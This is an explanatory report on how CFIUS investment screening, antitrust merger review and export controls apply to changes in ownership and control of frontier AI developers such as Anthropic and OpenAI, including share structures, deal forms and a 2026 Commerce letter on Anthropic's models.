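# Investment Screening and Merger Review as Controls on Who Owns Frontier AI

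## How control of an AI developer changes hands

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. Only a few companies do this, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training these models is very expensive, so developers sell shares, sign long contracts with chipmakers and cloud providers, and sometimes buy smaller rivals or hire away their staff. Any of these deals can change who decides what happens to a powerful model.

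Governments can examine some of these deals and stop them or attach conditions. They do so mainly through investment screening, which reviews foreign purchases and investments for national security risks, and merger review, in which an antitrust authority checks whether a deal would reduce competition. Whether either review applies depends considerably on the deal's legal form, and different forms transfer quite different things.

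### What an owner obtains

The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are probably the most important asset for safety. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A government can order a buyer to sell its shares back, but it cannot be sure of recovering every copy of the weights. The code for preparing data and training models is nearly as easy to copy, and a new owner would need it to build the next model.

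Staff are different because nobody can own them. Researchers know which experiments failed and why, and they can take that knowledge, much of it unwritten, to a competitor.

An owner also takes on the developer's computing contracts, which bring both capacity and debt-like obligations. Few buyers could take on Anthropic's. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in the company's IPO filings. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026.

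An investor with a small stake and a board seat may also learn much about what the company's unreleased models can do, where its security is weak, and who its customers are.

The last power that comes with control is the power to set policy. Whoever controls the board can decide how much testing precedes a release, whether to publish the weights, and which customers to refuse. Founders can also give this power to someone other than the shareholders. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation has approval rights over safety and security decisions and can halt a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the company's original restructuring plan.

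### Ownership, votes and influence

Economic ownership is a claim on a company's profits and on the proceeds if someone buys it. Voting power is the right to elect directors and approve major decisions. In a simple company, each share carries one vote, so voting power matches economic ownership. A company with a dual-class structure separates them by issuing some shares with extra votes, or with none. The practice is common among technology companies. Fifteen of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

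Anthropic takes the separation unusually far. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with US regulators before first selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
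| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake | None | Elects a majority of the board; no general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

According to Zinner, citing the final prospectus, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent after the November 2026 listing, before a small dilution from extra shares. Their combined 28 percent stake gave them no say in general shareholder votes. The founders held a single Class F share that carried more votes than all other shares combined, though it had no claim on profits.

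Even a buyer that acquired every Class A share, including the founders' own, would hold only 49.9 percent of the general vote. That vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the Class F share would outvote the buyer on all three. The trust would fill the other four. The buyer's best chance would be a disagreement among the founders. Lichtenberg explains that when a majority of them cannot agree, the Class F share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares.

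Class N stock generally converts to voting Class A stock when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to such a buyer, the new owner would have votes that Amazon never had, though still within the 49.9 percent ceiling.

Control of a company like this can also change hands without a sale. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust for now, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. The trustees choose their own successors. A founder's resignation or a new trustee could therefore matter more than a multibillion-dollar share purchase, and neither involves a buyer that a government could examine.

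Practical influence is harder to measure. It includes everything other than votes that gives managers a reason to listen, such as loans, supply contracts, and the threat of taking business elsewhere. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and in November bought about $1 billion of its stock. Other suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses rent payments. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Still, a company with commitments this large has obvious reasons to keep its suppliers content, whatever class of stock they hold.

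### Who controls the leading developers in late 2026

As at Anthropic, OpenAI's largest financial backers do not choose the board. When the company completed its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of the business, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time.

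Those percentages are out of date. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from NVIDIA and SoftBank. On those terms, the three would together own about 13 percent, and a holder of 26 percent that bought nothing would fall to under 23 percent. In November, the company reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The Foundation's control of the board is unaffected because it rests on special voting rights, not the size of its stake.

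As of November 20, 2026, the trust elects four of Anthropic's directors and the founders' share decides the other three. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent company. Meta develops its models in-house, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds stock with extra votes, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes. xAI is part of SpaceX, the rocket company led by Elon Musk, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in May 2026 to sell shares to the public.

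An outsider could not gain control of Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta just by buying shares from investors. The people who hold the decisive votes would have to agree, or lose those votes under the company's own rules. This is a barrier to a hostile takeover, but it does not stop the insiders from choosing a bad partner, and smaller developers often have no such protection.

### The forms a deal can take

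In a full purchase, the buyer acquires the whole company, including its weights, code, contracts and information. Its staff come too, but they can leave. In an asset sale, the developer sells particular things, such as code, patents or a trained model, and remains a separate company. In a license, the developer keeps ownership of such assets and lets another company use them. An exclusive license can come close to a sale in practice, because the developer gives up the right to let anyone else use the technology.

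A minority stake leaves the developer independent and gives the investor a share of the profits, sometimes with votes, a board seat or access to information. Investors in AI often combine a stake with a cloud partnership, in which one company supplies computing power and the developer pays for it or gives the supplier rights to sell its models. Amazon and NVIDIA signed computing agreements with OpenAI alongside their February investments.

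In these partnerships, the AI developer and its supplier depend on each other. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion of revenue, about 11 percent of its total, in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026. That gives Microsoft a reason to hesitate before cutting OpenAI off.

The license-and-hire deal, also called a reverse acqui-hire, is the form that has most troubled antitrust officials. An ordinary acqui-hire is a purchase of a company mainly for its staff, and was once a way to salvage something from a failed startup. *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026), by the law firm Torys, describes a newer version in which a large company hires a startup's core team and takes a nonexclusive license to its technology, but buys no shares. The startup still exists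 and owns its technology, but it is effectively a shell. Microsoft made such a deal with the AI startup Inflection in 2024, as did Nvidia with the chip designer Groq in 2025.

A public listing spreads ownership among many investors. Anthropic and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), and anyone with a brokerage account can now buy them on Nasdaq. At the same time, the company sold about $26 billion of nonvoting stock privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It chose those seven buyers but has no comparable say over who later buys its public shares. OpenAI may also go public. It submitted a confidential filing in June 2026 without settling on a date, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

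### Three legal gates

Investment screening focuses on who the buyer is. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, screens deals in the United States. As Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) explains, the committee can review deals that would give a foreign person control of a US business. It can also review certain smaller investments in a "TID US business", meaning a company that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The committee can negotiate conditions, and the President can block a deal. Most filings are voluntary, but an unreported deal stays open to review indefinitely. CFIUS cannot review a purchase by an American buyer with no foreign owner, however reckless that buyer may be.

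Merger review is about competition. The Clayton Act, the core American statute, forbids a company to acquire another's stock or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 lets the government review significant deals before they close. The general threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Torys. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice share the work. Their review does not focus on the buyer's nationality or safety record, so a rich buyer with no AI business might raise few competition concerns even if it would handle a dangerous model very badly.

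Export controls require a company to get a government license before it sends listed technology to certain foreign countries or foreign persons. The requirement can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a company in California shows controlled technical material to an engineer who is a foreign national, the law treats that as an export to the engineer's country, called a "deemed export". The requirement depends on whether the company transfers listed technology, not on whether its ownership changes. The lists also affect investment screening, because a foreign investor must in some cases notify CFIUS if the target makes critical technology that is subject to export controls.

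The table below gives rough ratings of each deal form for a developer based in the United States. The investment screening column assumes a foreign buyer or partner. "Caught" means that officials normally have the power to examine the deal or that the parties need a license, not that the deal fails.

| Deal form | Investment screening | Merger review | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | Usually caught | Usually caught, if large enough | Sometimes caught: when listed technology reaches foreign persons |
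| Minority stake | Sometimes caught: depends on the investor's rights and the target's business | Sometimes caught: depends on size and votes | Usually missed, unless the investor receives technical information |
| Cloud partnership without shares | Usually missed | Usually missed | Sometimes caught: depends on where the technology goes and who can see it |
| Asset sale or license | Sometimes caught: a sale of a whole business line more often than a license | Sometimes caught: a sale or exclusive license more often than a nonexclusive one | Sometimes caught: when a foreign recipient obtains listed technology |
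| License-and-hire deal | Usually missed | Usually missed before closing | Sometimes caught: when the new employer or its staff are foreign |
| Public listing | Usually missed for small, passive purchases | Usually missed for small purchases | Usually missed, since only shares change hands |

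## Which foreign investments in AI companies CFIUS can review

Congress set the limits of CFIUS's jurisdiction by statute, and the Treasury filled in the details in part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Most of that part dates from the Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). CFIUS can review a deal that gives a foreign person control of any US business. It can review a smaller purchase only if it is a "covered investment", which gives the investor certain rights in a TID US business. It would be very hard for an outsider to buy control of Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta, so for the largest developers the rules on covered investments matter most.

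### Foreign person, US business, control

The buyer must be a "foreign person". The term covers foreign nationals, governments and companies, and any entity that one of them controls. A fund incorporated in Delaware is therefore a foreign person if a foreign government controls it.

The target must be a US business, which means any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, regardless of who controls it. A French AI company's subsidiary in San Francisco would normally qualify, so CFIUS could examine a Chinese purchase of the French parent for its effect on the subsidiary.

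The third test is control, which has no fixed percentage threshold. The Treasury defines control as the power to decide important matters for the company, whether or not the holder uses it. Those matters include selling the main assets, choosing lines of business, appointing officers and setting policy on confidential technical information. The power can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a contract or a special share. The Class F share that Anthropic's founders hold jointly carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, so a foreign buyer of a similar share would probably have control, even if the share carried no claim on profits.

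Ordinary protections for minority investors, such as a veto over selling the whole company, do not amount to control on their own. A purchase of 10 percent or less of the votes also does not count as control if the buyer wants it solely as a passive investment. An investor with 9 percent of the votes and a veto over who becomes chief executive would find it harder to show that its investment is passive.

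### Rights that make a small stake reviewable

If the buyer does not gain control, the target must be a TID US business, which in the regulations means that it makes or develops critical technology, performs certain functions for listed critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data about US citizens. The investor must also gain at least one of three rights, which appear in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*:

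- access to "material nonpublic technical information" that the company holds
- a seat on the board, an observer's place at its meetings, or the right to nominate someone to the board
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the company's critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data

There is no minimum stake. An example in eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* treats a 4 percent holding with an observer seat as a covered investment.

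Under the Treasury's definition, the first right covers technical information only if someone would need it to make a critical technology, or if it concerns the design, location or operation of critical infrastructure. If a developer is a TID US business only because it holds personal data, a foreign investor could receive confidential briefings on how the company trains its models, and the briefings alone would not make the investment reviewable. Whether the models are critical technology therefore affects what CFIUS can review as well as who has to file.

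An investor with none of the three rights is outside the rules on covered investments, however much money it puts in. The Treasury also lets investors with ties to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom qualify as "excepted investors" if they meet further conditions. Their noncontrolling stakes are not covered investments, even with a board seat. CFIUS can still review a deal that gives an excepted investor control, but the parties do not have to file.

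Many foreigners invest in AI startups as limited partners in American venture capital funds, supplying money and leaving the decisions to a manager. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* sets out when such a partner falls outside review even with a seat on the fund's advisory board. A manager who is not a foreign person must run the fund exclusively, and the partner must have no power over the fund's investment decisions or the choice of manager. The partner must also gain none of the three rights in the companies the fund invests in. If the manager passes a startup's technical secrets to a foreign partner, that partner may have made a covered investment.

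The Treasury may also speed up reviews for familiar investors through its proposed Known Investor Program, on which it sought comments in early 2026. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) cautions against describing the program as changing CFIUS's jurisdiction.

### When the parties must file

In two situations filing is not voluntary, and the parties have to file at least 30 days before they complete the deal.

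The first concerns foreign states. The parties must file if the buyer acquires a "substantial interest" in a TID US business and a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer. The buyer's interest is substantial if it obtains at least 25 percent of the target's votes, and the government's is substantial if a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the buyer's votes. Nonvoting shares do not count, so a state fund could own 30 percent of a developer's stock in nonvoting shares without meeting this test.

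The second concerns export licenses. The parties must file if the target makes or develops a critical technology that it would need a US license to export to the investor. This applies even if the investor would not receive any technology, because the test is whether a hypothetical export to the investor's country would need a license. Until October 2020, the test was whether the technology was for use in certain sensitive industries, according to Wilson Sonsini's *CFIUS After FIRRMA Implementation*. The license test ties the duty to file to export policy, which can change suddenly.

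Two rules make the license test stricter. CFIUS considers the investor's shareholders, so a buyer from a country that needs no license may still have to file if a shareholder with 25 percent of its votes comes from a country that does. CFIUS also ignores most license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a license. The few it recognizes include one for encryption products and one for close partners, called Strategic Trade Authorization.

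Whether something is a critical technology depends on its status when the parties first sign a binding agreement or take an equivalent step, such as a public offer. If Commerce adds a product to a control list after that, the addition does not require the parties to file, although CFIUS may still be able to review the deal.

Of the 140 short-form filings in 2025, 51 were mandatory, according to Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, and CFIUS formally found two failures to comply with the filing requirement that year. Parties who are unsure whether they must file can ask CFIUS staff, but Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* notes that the answers are not binding. For this reason, Kirkland & Ellis (2026) were still advising companies in September 2026 to settle the critical technology question early.

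### Whether a frontier model is a critical technology

However powerful or dangerous a model is, it legally counts as a critical technology only if it falls into one of the six categories in eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies*. Four cover weapons, nuclear equipment, nuclear facilities and materials, and dangerous pathogens and toxins. The other two could plausibly cover a frontier model. One covers items on the Commerce Control List, the main US list of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, if Commerce controls them for certain reasons, such as national security or regional stability. The other covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

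For a while, model weights were on the list. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for Commerce, created a classification for them, 4E091, in its *AI Diffusion Rule*. The control left out models with openly published weights and closed models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Commerce put the license requirement among its regional stability controls, so on paper the largest closed models became critical technology for CFIUS purposes.

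Commerce never enforced the rule. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that a press release could not repeal a regulation and that the rule remained legally in effect. After that decision, Pillsbury, another law firm, advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule. Many people had prematurely treated the announcement as a repeal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, for instance, describes the rule as rescinded in May 2025.

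On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this also removed classification 4E091, which had been in law for 22 months. The Commerce Control List now has no entry for model weights as such.

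A foreign investor that signed a deal for an observer seat at a leading closed-model developer in, say, March 2026 arguably had to file with CFIUS, because the classification was still law then. CFIUS filings are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone filed on that ground or whether CFIUS would have wanted them to.

A developer may also have critical technology other than its models. Encryption software is on the control list, and so are the most advanced AI chips. To qualify, a company must produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop the technology, so buying such chips is not enough. A developer that designs its own advanced chips, as Google does, probably qualifies.

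### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The other possible category is section 1758, which Commerce has used against frontier models once. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter about two new models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that it had found some in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that officials acted after Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic, relayed a researcher's discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards.

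Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. On June 26, a second letter let a list of trusted organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a license. Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, though S&P Global (2026) describes the outcome as a partial reversal.

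Commerce gave two legal grounds. One was section 1758 itself, which allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce notify a company that it needs a license when the risk of the item reaching foreign military intelligence is unacceptable. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, goes privately to one company and does not add anything to the public control list.

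No published decision appears to settle whether this letter was enough to make the two models critical technology under CFIUS law, so any answer has to be inferred from the wording of the rules.

The statute's wording suggests that a technology can count as critical even if the government controls it only by informing a person that a license is required. The category for emerging technologies covers those "controlled under section 1758" and, unlike the category for listed items, does not mention a published list. The statute also gives informing a person of a license requirement as an example of an interim control. If that reading is correct, Anthropic was making critical technology from June 12, and it needed a license for every foreign country. Any foreign investor that signed for a board or observer seat during those weeks would have had to file, unless it was an excepted investor or qualified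 for one of a few other exemptions. The later withdrawal of the license requirement would probably not have removed the duty to file, because that duty depends on the technology's status at signing.

The argument against is that the control may not have been valid. Section 1758 requires agencies to identify emerging technologies together, with a period for public comment, before Commerce controls them. Earlier controls were issued as published rules, such as the August 2022 rule described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July 2026 that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review and needed none. A court might decide that Commerce cannot skip the identification step and still act under section 1758. If only the military intelligence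 ground survived, the letter would restrict certain users and uses, and the CFIUS definition has no category for such restrictions.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter on June 23. Much of the legal criticism, including the Harvard Law Review essay, disputes that letting a foreigner chat with a model counts as exporting it. Commerce had long treated remote use of software as a service outside export control. The objection is strong but matters less for CFIUS, because a model could be controlled technology even if chatting with it exports nothing. The same essay accepts that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

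A valid letter under section 1758 is probably enough, but it is doubtful that this letter was valid. A cautious investor would still have filed. The bigger problem is that investors may not know when such a letter exists. The June letter became public only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread, so another developer could receive a letter while a foreign investor is negotiating for a seat on its board. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, which would let both investors and developers see which models are covered.

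### Personal data and data centers

A large AI developer is probably a TID US business even if it has no critical technology, because it holds sensitive personal data about its users. The Treasury's definition of such data covers about ten kinds of identifiable information, including health conditions, precise location, fingerprints and other biometrics, and signs of financial distress. Most kinds count only if the company holds data on more than a million people or plans to. That threshold does not apply if the company tailors its products to US military or intelligence agencies.

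The definition predates chatbots and fits them awkwardly. It includes private messages only if they are between users of a service whose main purpose is communication between people, which may not cover conversations with a chatbot. However, people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and a popular service would quickly pass a million such users. CFIUS seems interested in personal data as a basis for reviewing AI investments. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads the committee's work, said in June 2026 that it asks whether developers train models on personal data that someone could misuse (MLex, 2026).

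Pilkerton also named data centers as a concern, but the rules on minority stakes cover few of them. The list of critical infrastructure includes data centers at the landing points of undersea cables but has no general entry for those that train AI models. An operator that also owns a power plant on the main electricity grid might qualify through the plant. Otherwise, a foreign investor could take a board seat at a data center company without review, unless the company held sensitive data or critical technology. CFIUS could review a purchase of control in any case.

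A foreign company that builds a new data center does not acquire an existing US business, so the ordinary test may not apply. The Congressional Research Service explains that CFIUS has separate powers over purchases and leases of land near military sites and within ports. These powers would cover some data center projects.

### A state fund buys 8 percent

Suppose a fund wholly owned by the government of a country other than the four favored ones buys 8 percent of the voting shares of an American frontier developer. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, the stake would cost $100 billion.

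In the first version, the fund also gets the right to send an observer to board meetings. The fund is a foreign person and the developer is a US business. An eight percent stake and an observer seat do not normally amount to control. But the developer has millions of users and holds sensitive data about many of them, so it is a TID US business. The observer seat therefore makes the purchase a covered investment, which CFIUS can review.

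The fund may still not have to file. Its share of the votes is far below the 25 percent threshold in the test for foreign states. The result of the license test depends on what else the developer makes, because model weights are no longer on the control list. If the developer designs advanced AI chips, whether the fund has to file depends on its country. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license to send such chips and the related technology to Singapore, so a Singaporean state fund would probably have to file. An Emirati government fund might not have to, because in July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies license-free access to advanced computing items.

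In the second version, the fund buys the same shares but gets no observer, no technical information and no say in decisions beyond its votes. CFIUS has no jurisdiction, assuming the fund really is passive and has no other arrangement that gives it control.

| What the developer has | 8 percent with an observer seat | 8 percent with no special rights |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive personal data only | Reviewable; filing is voluntary | Not reviewable |
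| Critical technology that needs a license for the fund's country | Reviewable; the parties must file | Not reviewable |
| Neither | Not reviewable | Not reviewable |

The fund in the second version might later ask for the observer seat. CFIUS could then review the new right as a covered investment, even if the fund bought no more shares.

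## How CFIUS judges a buyer and what it can impose

If CFIUS reviews the state fund's purchase of an 8 percent stake with an observer seat, it cannot oppose the deal just because the investor is foreign or the developer's models are powerful. Its published risk framework requires credible evidence of a national security risk and a three-part analysis of that risk.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

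- Threat is the foreign person's intent and capability to impair US national security.
- Vulnerability is how far the nature of the US business leaves it open to such harm.
- Consequence is the damage to national security that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability.

The threat depends on the investor. With a state fund, officials would want to know who directs it, whether it kept earlier promises to CFIUS, and who its other partners are. A fund from a friendly country can still pose a threat if it works closely with Chinese technology companies, because it could pass what it learns to them.

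The vulnerability depends on the developer and on what the deal gives the investor. An observer might only hear about unreleased models, while a majority owner could tell staff to hand over the weights.

The consequence depends on what the models can do and whether an adversary could get the same capabilities elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service with the weights of Anthropic's Mythos 5 could search American networks for security flaws without anyone monitoring its use of the model, but it would gain little from the weights of a model no better than freely available ones. Both factors can change within a year, so CFIUS could reach opposite conclusions about the same investor and developer a year apart.

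In July 2026, CFIUS published a matrix that sorts common risks into eight categories. The table below applies five of them to an AI developer. The matrix does not mention AI, so the middle column is an interpretation, but the conditions are based on samples CFIUS has published.

| Risk category | What it could mean at an AI developer | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer | The buyer copies weights or training code, or learns unpublished methods | Limits on access, separate networks, restricted communication with the investor |
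| Cybersecurity | The buyer weakens the developer's defenses or leaves a way in for others | Security plans that CFIUS approves, periodic source code reviews |
| Personal data security | The buyer reads users' conversations | Controls on who can see the data and where the company stores it |
| Product integrity | The buyer alters a model that the military relies on | A duty to keep existing development processes, outside audits |
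| Supply assurance | The buyer cuts off government customers | Guaranteed supply for a set period, notice before any change |

It is less clear how CFIUS would treat a friendly but careless buyer. The regulations define threat by intent and capability, which suggests someone who might do harm on purpose. The matrix is broader, since it includes investors that might "take actions that could result in" harm and is meant to prevent technology transfers, intended or not. An owner that cut the security budget until someone stole the weights would fit that wording. An owner that rushed a dangerous model to market is a harder case, because none of the eight categories covers unsafe release as such.

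CFIUS must also find that other laws, apart from the president's emergency economic powers, do not give the government adequate authority to deal with the risk. That finding is arguable for model weights, because Commerce could still restrict them by private letter, as it did with Anthropic, and authority counts under the test even if no one has used it.

Nine departments and White House offices sit on CFIUS, and few of their staff can judge what a model is capable of. In 2025, the Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis staffed by scientists, engineers and data specialists. The law firm HSF Kramer expects CFIUS to ask more detailed technical questions about AI deals as a result.

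### From filing to presidential decision

The parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. A declaration is cheaper but may only add a month, because CFIUS can respond by asking for a notice. A notice goes through these stages:

1. The parties send a draft, CFIUS staff comment on it, and the clock starts once CFIUS accepts the final version.
2. The committee has 45 days for its review. It can clear the deal at this point.
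3. If it needs more time, it can investigate for another 45 days, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances.
4. If it finds a risk that no conditions would resolve, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

This adds up to 120 days at most, but difficult cases often take longer. When time is running out, the parties can ask to withdraw and refile the notice, which restarts the clock. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that some advisers tell companies to allow five or six months. Government shutdowns also stop the clock, and those that affected the 2025 cases stopped it for more than 120 days in total.

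The president can prohibit a deal or order the buyer to sell what it bought. Congress barred courts from reviewing the president's findings, but a federal appeals court held in *Ralls* (2014) that the parties must be allowed to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

Once CFIUS clears a deal, the parties have a "safe harbor", which means that neither the committee nor the president can reopen the deal unless someone gave false information or materially broke a mitigation agreement (the conditions the parties accepted). This makes sense for a business that changes slowly, but AI developers can change quickly. CFIUS might clear an investor when the company's best model is a mediocre chatbot, then be unable to reconsider when the company trains something much more dangerous, unless the investor seeks a larger stake or new rights.

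### The 2025 figures

The CFIUS (2026) annual report for 2025, released on August 7, 2026, covers 347 transactions, of which 207 were notices and 140 declarations.

| 2025 filings and inquiries | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarations cleared | 92 of 140 |
| Declarations that led to a request for a full notice | 36 |
| Notices investigated | 114 of 207 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61, of which parties refiled 51 |
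| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Deals abandoned over security concerns or proposed conditions | 7 |
| Presidential orders to divest | 2 |
| Official inquiries into deals that nobody had reported | 62 |

Parties withdrew 58 of the 114 notices that CFIUS investigated, or just over half, after the investigation had begun. HSF Kramer says that 28 percent of investigated notices were withdrawn, but that figure is the share of all notices. According to CFIUS, in most of these withdrawals officials had told the parties that the deal posed a security risk, and the parties wanted more time to consider the conditions on offer.

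Only nine deals failed on security grounds, against 207 notices filed. Seven were abandoned and two were stopped by presidential order. This could mean that most foreign investment is harmless or that investors who expect a refusal do not file, and the figures don't show which. They also count a refiled notice twice, which inflates the totals for countries whose cases take longer. Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, but Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most distinct deals.

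### Conditions and how officials check them

A mitigation agreement can restrict who sees the company's technology, keep its computer networks separate from the investor's, require certain operations to stay in the United States, and limit what the investor and the company may say to each other. It can also require a government-approved security officer or director, or a proxy agreement, under which approved Americans vote the foreign owner's shares. The government uses similar arrangements for foreign-owned defense contractors.

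For the state fund, an agreement might let the observer hear about the developer's finances but require the person to leave when directors discuss unreleased models. It might also bar the fund's staff from the systems that hold the weights and have an outside auditor check the access logs. These terms are easy enough to write, but the logs show only what the company records, so the auditor would not learn from them that an engineer had described a training method over dinner.

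President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump allowed it in June, after a second review, on the unusual condition that the government receive a "golden share," which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. A similar share in an AI developer could in principle let the government veto publishing model weights or storing them abroad.

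The Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each new agreement. They receive regular reports, talk to the company's security staff and outside monitors, and can inspect its premises. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025, but agencies made only 40 site visits that year, so most companies had none. Paul, Weiss reports 79 visits in 2024 and attributes the drop to the shutdowns.

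Dechert notes that a final rule the Treasury issued in November 2024 raised the maximum fine from $250,000 to $5 million per violation, and allows fines as high as the value of the deal for breaking an agreement. Earlier that year, the Treasury had announced a $60 million fine against T-Mobile, whose agreement dated from its merger with Sprint. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly. A breach at an AI developer would look roughly similar, except that the developer also holds model weights, which would let a rival reproduce its main product. CFIUS disclosed no new fines for 2025.

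CFIUS is also imposing fewer conditions. It attached conditions to 25 notices in 2025, about 12 percent, compared with 35 cases in 2023, about 21 percent of distinct deals, though the two percentages have different bases. The America First Investment Policy, a presidential memorandum of February 2025, is probably part of the reason. It directed CFIUS to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements and to ask for concrete actions that companies can finish within a set time. The law firm Paul, Weiss suggests that more deals may now be cleared without conditions, abandoned or prohibited.

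Time-limited conditions suit a company that has to move its servers or sell one division, but they work poorly for an AI developer because it keeps training new models. A limit on an investor's access to model weights needs to last as long as the investor holds its stake.

### A fast track for familiar investors

The same memorandum called for a faster process for investors from allied and partner countries that keep their distance from adversaries such as China. The Treasury responded with the Known Investor Program, which it has piloted since 2025 with a small group of frequent filers. They complete a long questionnaire about their ownership, management and foreign ties before they have a particular deal to report. The program was still a pilot in September 2026, and officials expected to introduce it in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next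 year, official says*).

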